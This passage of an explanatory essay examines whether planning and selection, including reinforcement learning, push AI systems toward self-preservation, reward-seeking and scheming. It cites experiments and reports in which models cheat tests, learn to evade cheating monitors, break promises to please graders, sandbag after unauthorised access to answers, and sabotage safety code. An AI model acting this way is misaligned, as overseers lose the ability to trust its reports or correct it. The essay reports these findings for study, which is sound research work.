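If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on, and no two of those goals share a counterpart. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on. That is three-quarters when there are three states to return to, as in the robot example, and 99% when there are 99.

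Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the set. They also assume a finite world, no negative rewards, a high γ and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

The result depends mostly on the random choice. The proof doesn't use what the agent learned, only that training leaves the rewards of unseen states open, so the share would be the same whether training was careful or careless. The result also doesn't cover an agent whose training included the shutdown state, because the swap could then change which actions were best in training.

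The coin agent is evidence that training doesn't produce goals at random. In new levels it often still ran to the end, whereas it would have gone somewhere arbitrary if its goal had assigned random rewards to unseen states. An orderly goal like this can still be the wrong one, and may favour avoiding shutdown. Whether it does depends on how training extends goals to new situations, and we can't determine that by counting possible goals.

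### How strong does the thesis have to be?

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Instrumental convergence supports the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity only if it shows that many agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, rather than just some power, and would accept the harm to people.

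One informal defence is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that wrong goals can be harmless, as in a system that slightly overvalues green tea. The defence works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or care enough about something else to outweigh that concern. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but the known examples are much less extreme, and many involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

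He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it wouldn't, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is an old model and an answer in a chat doesn't show what a model would do during a long task. But Thorstad is still right that minor mistakes in a system's goals don't establish that it would accept a catastrophe.

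He makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that want to disempower people. This objection matters for existential risk, but much less for whether planning leads to a drive for self-preservation.

Another objection replaces the off state in the robot example with "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states where the robot only counts sheep. The robot can move freely among these states but never leave them. Nine of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so with independent rewards, going there is the robot's best choice in three cases out of four. If that is a good prediction, people can solve the problem by offering AI systems a Dreamland. If it is a bad prediction because any sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, then counting states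 was never a good guide to whether agents avoid shutdown.

The second answer seems right. An agent that wants to build a bridge would find all nine states equally useless and would have the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being off. This supports Omohundro's original argument, but only by assuming that the agent's goal concerns the outside world. The theorems were meant to hold without such assumptions.

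Thorstad also questions whether reshuffling rewards can show how real agents are likely to behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a possible robber, but it doesn't show that this person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. An AI system's likely behaviour similarly depends on which goals training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar partly address this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they choose among those goals at random, which is open to the same objection.

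### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the thesis and tries to identify it without assuming rewards at every step. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. They maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own ranking. At each position, an agent has a set of lotteries available, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. An agent in a more powerful position has a wider set.

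He then considers a "random agent", whose goals are unknown. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no ranking is ruled out, and it isn't indifferent between everything. Tarsney proves the following about four ways of comparing power:

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other, and more | More likely to choose it |
| A set that surrounds the other's on every side | Almost certain to choose it |
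| A relabelled copy of the other's set, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A set that surrounds a relabelled copy of the other's | More likely to choose it |

Survival usually meets the condition in the first row. A living agent can bring about roughly what would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Unlike the comparisons that allow relabelling, this one also avoids the Dreamland problem, because it never substitutes counting sheep for an outcome in the outside world. However, avoiding the problem this way requires a very demanding condition. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and the first two comparisons then give no answer.

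Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which position is better depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

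| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes (utility 1) and dislikes one (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (1) and dislikes three (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most agents in that position would want such power, unless seeking it had severe drawbacks or they already expected to do very well without it. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks.

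Gaining power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to mean taking it from someone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Neither paper shows that planners won't protect themselves. Thorstad's objections count most against the claim that planners would do so no matter what they had to sacrifice. Tarsney's results support the weaker claim that surviving is the better choice under most goals if it requires little sacrifice and leaves all the agent's other options open.

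### Planning and copying

Instrumental convergence needs an agent that represents a goal and can foresee what its actions will lead to. It can apply to a single agent with no ancestors, offspring or rivals. Selection needs heredity and competition, and can work on programs that represent nothing at all. The two mechanisms make different predictions about the same drives:

| Drive | If an agent plans for a goal | If replicators undergo selection |
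|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Yes, while survival serves the goal | Only if survival leads to more copies of the traits behind it |
| Replication | Sometimes, as insurance or to get more done | Yes, because better copiers take over |
| Resources | Yes, including reserves for needs it foresees | Only as far as they lead to more copies |
| Parasitism | If using others is the cheapest means | If others' copying machinery is accessible and using it speeds up copying |
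| Deception | If it expects a false belief to help | If others respond to a signal and interests conflict |

Tierra's programs are the clearest case of replicators without goals. They therefore don't meet Omohundro's first premise, yet they multiply, and parasites evolve among them. The original program does nothing to prolong its own life, and its lineage can last only because it makes copies before the system removes it.

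In the opposite case, someone builds one machine that can plan, gives it a task and never copies it. There are no variants for selection to act on, so selection arguments predict nothing about what the machine will do. Instrumental convergence predicts that it will avoid damage until the task is complete, because it can't finish the task if it stops working.

Replication has a different role in each account. In the later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro says that a rational system may copy itself, and would spread the copies out, so that losing one matters less. It would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. A planner might therefore refuse to make a copy that could develop different goals. Under selection, however, a mutated descendant takes over if it leaves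 more copies, whatever its ancestors were inclined to do.

Omohundro's argument also predicts that most planners will keep their goals unchanged. But in Ackley and Littman's simulation, inherited preferences drifted across generations once they no longer affected survival. The agents could not foresee this drift and had no reason to prevent it.

Foresight also affects how agents acquire resources. Avida's hardest logic function never evolved when the steps towards it went unrewarded, but a planner that knew about the final reward could have worked through those steps anyway. A planner could also store energy for a shortage that none of its ancestors had experienced, whereas selection could favour energy storage only after shortages had affected which organisms reproduced.

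### Sacrifice for kin

The two accounts differ most visibly when an organism can give up some of its own resources to help its relatives. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) let Avida's organisms give away the energy that runs their programs. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50. Organisms started with 100 units and could donate up to 100 times.

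The original organism could only copy itself. Mutations could add an instruction that gave energy to a neighbouring parent or offspring, one that gave it to a random neighbour, or one that had no effect. Across 50 populations, organisms evolved to make nearly the maximum number of donations to kin. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the kin instruction, organisms used the random donation less often than the instruction with no effect, so selection worked against indiscriminate giving.

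Hamilton's rule explains the difference. These organisms reproduced sexually, so parents and offspring shared roughly half their genes through descent. A donation to kin therefore brought the giver's genes a benefit of about 25, half of 50, at a cost of 5. By the same rule, giving should spread whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. Clune and colleagues found that the benefit had to be about three times the cost, which is reasonably close for such a simple rule.

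Kinship matters here only because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. When the researchers added an instruction that donated only to organisms with very similar genomes, it displaced the instruction that donated to kin. Organisms used the new instruction about 90 times each and the kin instruction fewer than ten times.

They also tested a green-beard gene, which produces a visible marker and makes its carriers help others with that marker. In Avida, the marker was having made at least one green-beard donation. This method lost to giving based on similarity, although it had seemed the most accurate. An organism that donated once qualified for as much help as one that donated a hundred times, so selection favoured giving the minimum. When the researchers raised the minimum to 25, 50 and 100 donations, giving rose to each new level but hardly beyond it.

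Giving also stayed near the maximum when organisms helped only those that donated exactly as often as they did. Givers and recipients were then generally not close relatives, since turning one's 100-instruction genome into the other's would have taken about 53 changes on average. The sacrifice benefited copies of the same trait, even in organisms that were not close relatives.

*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested a larger sacrifice. Organisms could evolve to run an instruction that had a 5% chance of killing them. When one died this way, nearby organisms with at most three genetic differences from it had offspring that ran five times as fast. Across 30 populations, an average of 12.5% of organisms evolved to run the instruction, compared with 0.09% when the death didn't help other organisms. In another version, the death instead slowed the offspring of unrelated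 neighbours, and 7.1% ran the instruction.

The theory behind these predictions is still debated. Some recent papers argue that inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, can't explain extreme altruism in social insects. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed problems rest on misunderstandings. The Avida results don't depend on who is right, because the researchers compared populations that differed only in whether the sacrifice helped relatives or harmed unrelated rivals.

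They do show that selection can favour behaviour that shortens an organism's life. The condition that made survival attractive in Tarsney's analysis also doesn't hold in this experiment. An organism that stays alive and does nothing can't give its neighbours the benefit its death would have given them, so each choice offers something the other does not.

A planner might sacrifice itself too, if its death served its goal better than its survival. It would do so for any agent that would carry on its goal, even one with a completely different design. The Avida organisms, by contrast, represented no goal and sacrificed themselves for genetically similar neighbours. The researchers supplied the donation and suicide instructions, so the experiments show when selection favours sacrifice, but not how easily sacrifice would evolve without them.

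### What digital evolution can test

Most experiments with digital organisms can neither confirm nor refute instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about agents that choose means to an end. The parasites in Tierra and Stringmol had no goals, and neither did the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test, though their behaviour can resemble what a planner would do. The evolved altruists had no goals either, so they are not a counterexample.

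The experiments on evolved preferences are more relevant, because they concern which goals agents have. Turner, Krakovna and Tarsney each treat unknown goals as equally likely in some respect, but selection makes some goals more likely than others. Ackley and Littman's agents, for instance, came to value food. Such results could replace the assumption of random goals with evidence of the goals a particular process produces. That evidence could show that a drive for survival is more or less likely than the theorems suggest, since selection removes goals that get agents killed early but can also favour goals that help an agent's relatives but harm the agent.

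Singh and colleagues' worm-eater comes closest to a direct test because it could plan. However, people built its planner, and it never had to decide whether to keep running. None of the other experiments with digital organisms required an evolved planner to make that decision either.

Researchers could test this by evolving agents that plan and then moving them to a world where they can no longer reproduce. In some trials, avoiding shutdown would help the agents reach their goals, and in others it would make no difference. If they avoid shutdown only as a means to their goals, they should do so only in the first kind of trial. If they also evolved a separate drive to survive, they should avoid shutdown in both.

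## What does current AI training select for?

Language models can represent goals and plan towards them, so arguments about planning and arguments about selection may both apply to them. Of the two main ways developers train these models, only reinforcement learning closely resembles selection.

In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual text more likely. The model's predictions don't change what the documents contain, so pretraining doesn't select for ways of influencing events. But the model does learn about a wide range of behavior, including how people cheat, flatter and pass tests.

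In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader may be another language model or a program that tests code the model wrote. With GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

These updates strengthen whatever patterns of computation tend to come before a high score, whether or not they caused it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning selects among these patterns, and because people choose the grader, this is the breeder setting.

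### From rewards to the replicator equation

Suppose a model has several strategies for a task, such as working out the answer, guessing and copying a hint. It picks strategy *i* with probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

where θᵢ is a preference that training can adjust. This rule is called softmax. If strategy *i* earns an average reward of *rᵢ*, the model as a whole earns r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. A small increase in θᵢ changes that average at the rate

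∂r̄/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Ordinary gradient training changes each θᵢ in proportion to this quantity. The natural policy gradient instead measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's behaviour. This cancels the factor *pᵢ*, so each θᵢ changes at the rate *rᵢ* − r̄.

Under softmax, the relative growth rate of a probability equals the rise in its own preference minus the average rise across all strategies. With the natural gradient, that average is zero, because the gains and losses relative to r̄ cancel out. The result is

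dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change. Reward takes the place of fitness, and a strategy's share grows if its reward is above average. If each strategy has some amount *s* of a trait, the average amount changes at the rate Cov(*r*, *s*), which is the selection term of the Price equation. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), several standard learning rules turn into the replicator equation as their steps become very small.

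The ordinary gradient keeps the extra factor *pᵢ*, which holds back rare strategies. Suppose there are only two strategies, and the better one has probability *p* and earns *d* more than the other. Then

natural gradient: dp/dt = d · p(1 − p)

ordinary gradient: dp/dt = 2d · p²(1 − p)²

When *p* is small, growth is roughly proportional to *p* with the natural gradient but to *p*² with the ordinary one. The ordinary gradient slows a rare strategy in two ways. The model seldom tries the strategy, so its preference seldom rises, and any rise adds little to a small probability. The natural gradient removes the first effect. The table shows how long the better strategy takes to reach a probability of one half, in units of 1/*d*.

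| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

The figures in both columns depend on the step size, so it makes more sense to compare them within each column. Lowering the starting probability from 10% to 0.1% triples the time with the natural gradient and multiplies it by about 76 with the ordinary gradient.

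The table is only a guide to the general pattern, because language models don't store a separate preference for each strategy, and GRPO partly offsets the handicap by enlarging the signal when scores in a group vary little. The research group Geodesic describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model of how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning.

### How this differs from evolution

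Mutations are random, and selection can only choose among their results. Reinforcement learning instead estimates how to change each weight to make successful attempts more likely. It still can't strengthen a behavior the model never produces, but a pretrained model's attempts are far more purposeful than random mutations, so the model is much more likely to find an elaborate strategy.

Reinforcement learning also usually trains a single set of weights. Different ways of responding compete within that one network, and the variation comes from the model's repeated attempts. Because these strategies share weights, strengthening one can strengthen or weaken others, even on tasks outside the training. In Avida, by contrast, a mutation in one organism doesn't change its neighbours' code.

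Unlike a digital organism, a pretrained model already has concepts such as "test", "grader" and "what the user wants" before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a goal, and not just a drive, without having to build these concepts first.

The most important difference for the PNAS claim is that a model in training doesn't have to copy itself. The training program updates and stores the weights, so a model that copied itself to another computer would gain no advantage in training unless a task rewarded it. In Cicala and colleagues' Z80 soup, programs evolved without any copying code once the system did the copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore lacks the pressure that produced parasites in Tierra and Stringmol. A model might still copy itself to achieve some other goal, and people later choose between finished models and agents, but both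 are separate from selection during training.

### Traits that spread with the reward

The tag in the Price equation example spread because the fastest copier happened to carry it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes reinforcement learning. Their population consists of pairs of prompts and answers. In place of the number of copies, they use ω, the probability of a pair after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of a trait *s* is then

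ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

The same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Δ*s* is therefore zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, leaving only the selection term.

The researchers trained a small language model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. In five versions of the experiment, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. They ran each version three times, with 12,800 answers per run. Afterwards they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answers changed with the hint.

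Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints ended up having almost no effect on the other models. This makes sense, because copying a hint beats guessing among four options only if the hint is right more than 25% of the time.

Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy and treat it as a hitchhiking trait, because the definition of the reward did not include the hints. But copying hints raised the score, whereas the tag had no effect. Copying hints is closer to the foragers' taste for sweetness, which helped them until a useless berry appeared.

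The changes calculated from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured ones. Since the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that the sampling worked. The equation explains changes between two versions of a model but can't forecast a whole training run.

The same researchers also tracked 15 features, which are patterns of activity inside a network, while a larger model learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving afterward. Training can therefore change a model internally in ways nobody chose, even if the reward is correct.

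### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning, differs from reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An agent playing a boat-racing game spun its boat to collect points, which was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward to seek. Conversely, a model that could fake its test results may hold back because it expects a grader to notice. It behaves as intended, but only because it is seeking reward.

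The main reason to expect reward-seeking to spread is that it works on many kinds of task. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model both pass software tests and write essays, whereas a trick for passing one company's tests may be useless for essays. Each time reward-seeking raises the score on one task, the training update may also make the model more likely to do it on others.

*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a toy model. On each type of task, or environment, the average reward is

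r̄ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where *p* is the probability that the model reasons about its reward, *a* is its average reward when it does and *b* is its average reward when it doesn't. The model can improve at both, and either can eventually lead to perfect scores. The outcome therefore depends on which improves first and how far each improvement carries over to other environments.

Training in a single environment can favor reward-seeking over task-specific skill if reward-seeking starts with a higher average reward and task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also favor reward-seeking that has no initial advantage if the model improves at it faster. Training across many environments favors reward-seeking further if reasoning about reward carries over between them and task-specific skill doesn't.

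A simplified calculation shows how much the number of environments can matter. Suppose training uses the ordinary gradient, and reward-seeking has a constant advantage until task-specific skill catches up after 5 units of time on the scale of the table above. Suppose also that practice in any other environment adds a tenth as much to reward-seeking as practice in the environment itself. In a single environment, reward-seeking that starts at 1% would need 54 units to reach 50%, but its advantage lasts only 5. With 100 environments, it grows about 11 times as fast and reaches 50% just before the advantage ends. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 environments to reach 50% in time.

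The toy model has the same general pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to dominate, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If this holds for real models, starting with very little reward-seeking would delay the problem but wouldn't rule it out, because developers keep adding environments.

The toy model's assumptions favour this outcome in some cases and may be wrong in others. It sorts every attempt into two types and assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the trained model when it does think about reward. A commenter on the essay suggested adding a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking only works on top of task-specific skill, a model may do better to put all its effort into the task. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks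 but isn't reward-seeking.

More varied training should favour any strategy that works widely, including seeking reward and doing what the user wants. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, the two motives would earn the same reward, and selection would favour neither. A reward-seeking model gains an advantage when graders make mistakes it can exploit, or when its motive helps it learn what graders reward.

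Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out trait selection decomposition, a more formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. It could help developers find out why an unwanted trait is spreading and remove the cause before training ends.

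### Fitness-seeking and scheming

A model could pursue goals other than reward and still do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider closely related motives. It calls this family of motives fitness-seeking, which means aiming at whatever gets a model's behaviour reinforced, selected or deployed.

A model might want a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. It might instead care only about what reinforces the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, that quantity is the return

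Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.5, an action that brings 3 points now has a higher return than one that brings 5 points on the next step, because those 5 points count as 2.5. A model that wanted the most reward for the whole episode would take the 5. When there is a single reward at the end, as is common with language models, the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

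Other models might have the goal of being deployed, or of continuing to influence how the AI behaves, even if that means giving up reward now. Redwood Research calls these models influence-seekers.

A schemer also behaves well in training, but it wants influence for the sake of something else, such as a goal it hopes to achieve years later. It has to reason that pleasing the grader now will help it reach that goal. Fitness-seekers don't need this extra step, because they want selection itself or something close to it. Redwood Research argues that the step may disappear or never develop if it never changes what the model does in training. Training could also produce a mix of narrower motives that happen to score well together.

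This is a plausible reason to expect fitness-seeking more often than scheming, but not a strong one. When an inherited preference stopped affecting the behaviour of Ackley and Littman's agents, selection stopped maintaining it but didn't actively remove it. Whether training gradually removes unused reasoning from language models is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much effort the reasoning takes.

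The distinction affects how easily developers could notice a problem. Suppose they truthfully offer a model complete control over its training inside a sealed computer. In theory, a model that only wants reward for the current episode will set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker or a schemer has a reason to refrain. In practice, a reward-seeker may also refrain if it doesn't believe the offer.

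A model that seeks reward for the current episode also has less reason to plan a takeover, because most episodes end before a takeover could bring it reward. The risk is greater if the model treats its entire deployment as one episode.

Training away visible reward-seeking could make the problem worse. When Ofria's Avida system deleted organisms that copied themselves quickly in a test, the organisms evolved to copy slowly only during the test. Redwood Research expects a similar effect if developers keep selecting against models that reveal their motives, because influence-seekers and schemers would be more likely to survive that selection.

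Monitors that watch for cheating have the same weakness. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways it can't detect. Their method instead confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitors missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They used only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work as well on the largest models.

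### Testing for reward-seeking in o3

A model whose goal is to help users behaves the same as one whose goal is to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI responded, so the models couldn't just imitate an example. If *R* is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the grader's influence is

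gap = R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Comparing two copies also helps with a problem from the team's earlier tests. A model that learned only about the grader's preference sometimes inferred that users wanted the same thing, so it could have followed the grader to help users.

The researchers applied this method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They combined three choices of coding style with all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. For each version, they made two copies per combination, or 36 copies, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

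On average, the later versions sided more with the grader, whichever authority it was paired with. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise in about 300 attempts each.

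| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, where a model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences. In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and broke its promise.

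To check the method, the team tested it on models whose motives they partly knew. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had acquired a more general tendency to please graders.

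This is much better evidence of a goal than anything from Tierra or Avida, because the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader. The evidence doesn't show whether approval was the model's final goal or a means to another one. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both cases.

The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models didn't always recall them during a task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking, though the two experiments differ in too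 many ways to show why their results differed.

Other evidence suggests that reward-seeking is not limited to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite several cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models:

- A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In about 5% of sampled training attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.
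- Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. OpenAI has also studied how models came to reason more about grading and oversight during capabilities-focused training. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had mainly tried to find out how it was scored.

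### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns reward hacking can also develop other traits. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the coding environments the company used to train Claude. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

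No grader rewarded the sabotage, so it looks like a correlated trait. Anthropic explains the link between cheating and sabotage by what the model learned in pretraining. In its view, a model that answers as an "assistant" is playing a human-like character, and training mostly adjusts which character it plays. Rewarding the model for cheating on code therefore makes it more likely to play a person who cheats, and in human writing such people often do other bad things too.

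A language model can also connect two behaviours because people connect them. This has no close parallel in digital organisms, whose correlated traits come from genes that happen to occur together or code that affects several functions. Developers can use this link to reduce the wider misbehaviour. If the training instructions allow cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions, so its cheating is weaker evidence about its character. This method, called inoculation prompting, works in part, but Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

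A later study that used only reinforcement learning found reward hacking without egregious misalignment, so cheating doesn't always lead to sabotage. How far the misbehavior spreads may depend on what the model already knew about cheating and how it interprets the reward. If a model's only visible fault is cheating on tests, a developer can't assume that it is safe in other respects, but the cheating doesn't prove that the model has a hidden plan either.

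### Selecting for good traits

If bad behaviour can spread beyond the tasks that reward it, good behaviour might do the same. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh et al., OpenAI, 2026) tested this by training models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

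OpenAI did not publish the details of its environments and training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, for 100 updates of 512 attempts each. They reproduced the main results. The model did better on these traits in areas left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it was more robust to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

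These experiments count against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably makes models selfish. They fit the view that it strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, along with traits the model already associates with that behavior. But a reward-seeking model would also score well on such benchmarks if it had learned that graders reward honesty. The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help distinguish honest models from reward-seeking ones. Researchers could teach copies of the improved models that graders now reward dishonesty, while users and developers still want the truth, and see whether the copies remain honest.

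## Will competition between AI agents breed selfish ones?

Reinforcement learning selects among ways of responding within a single network. After training, selection continues among whole models, prompts and agents. Companies release some models and shelve others, developers copy the prompts that work best, and customers drop agents that cost too much. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this competition will favour selfish AI.

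### The dispute so far

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for evolution: many different systems exist (variation), some do better than others (selection), and developers copy features of the successful ones (heredity). He argues that economic and military competition will then push companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which he expects to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, summarises his argument and replies to it.

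Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, which his conditions don't guarantee. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated too, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

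They don't assume that domesticated AI would be safe, since people also breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also don't think market competition must erode safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

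In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings, but warned that recent developments are pushing AI towards the ecosystem setting. One of their reasons is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken people's ability to control AI, whereas farmers selected animals for traits that had no effect on control. A figure reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates this difference.

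Boudry responded in an essay, and in July PNAS published a condensed version as a letter. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he thinks the PNAS paper overstates how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. It also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm.

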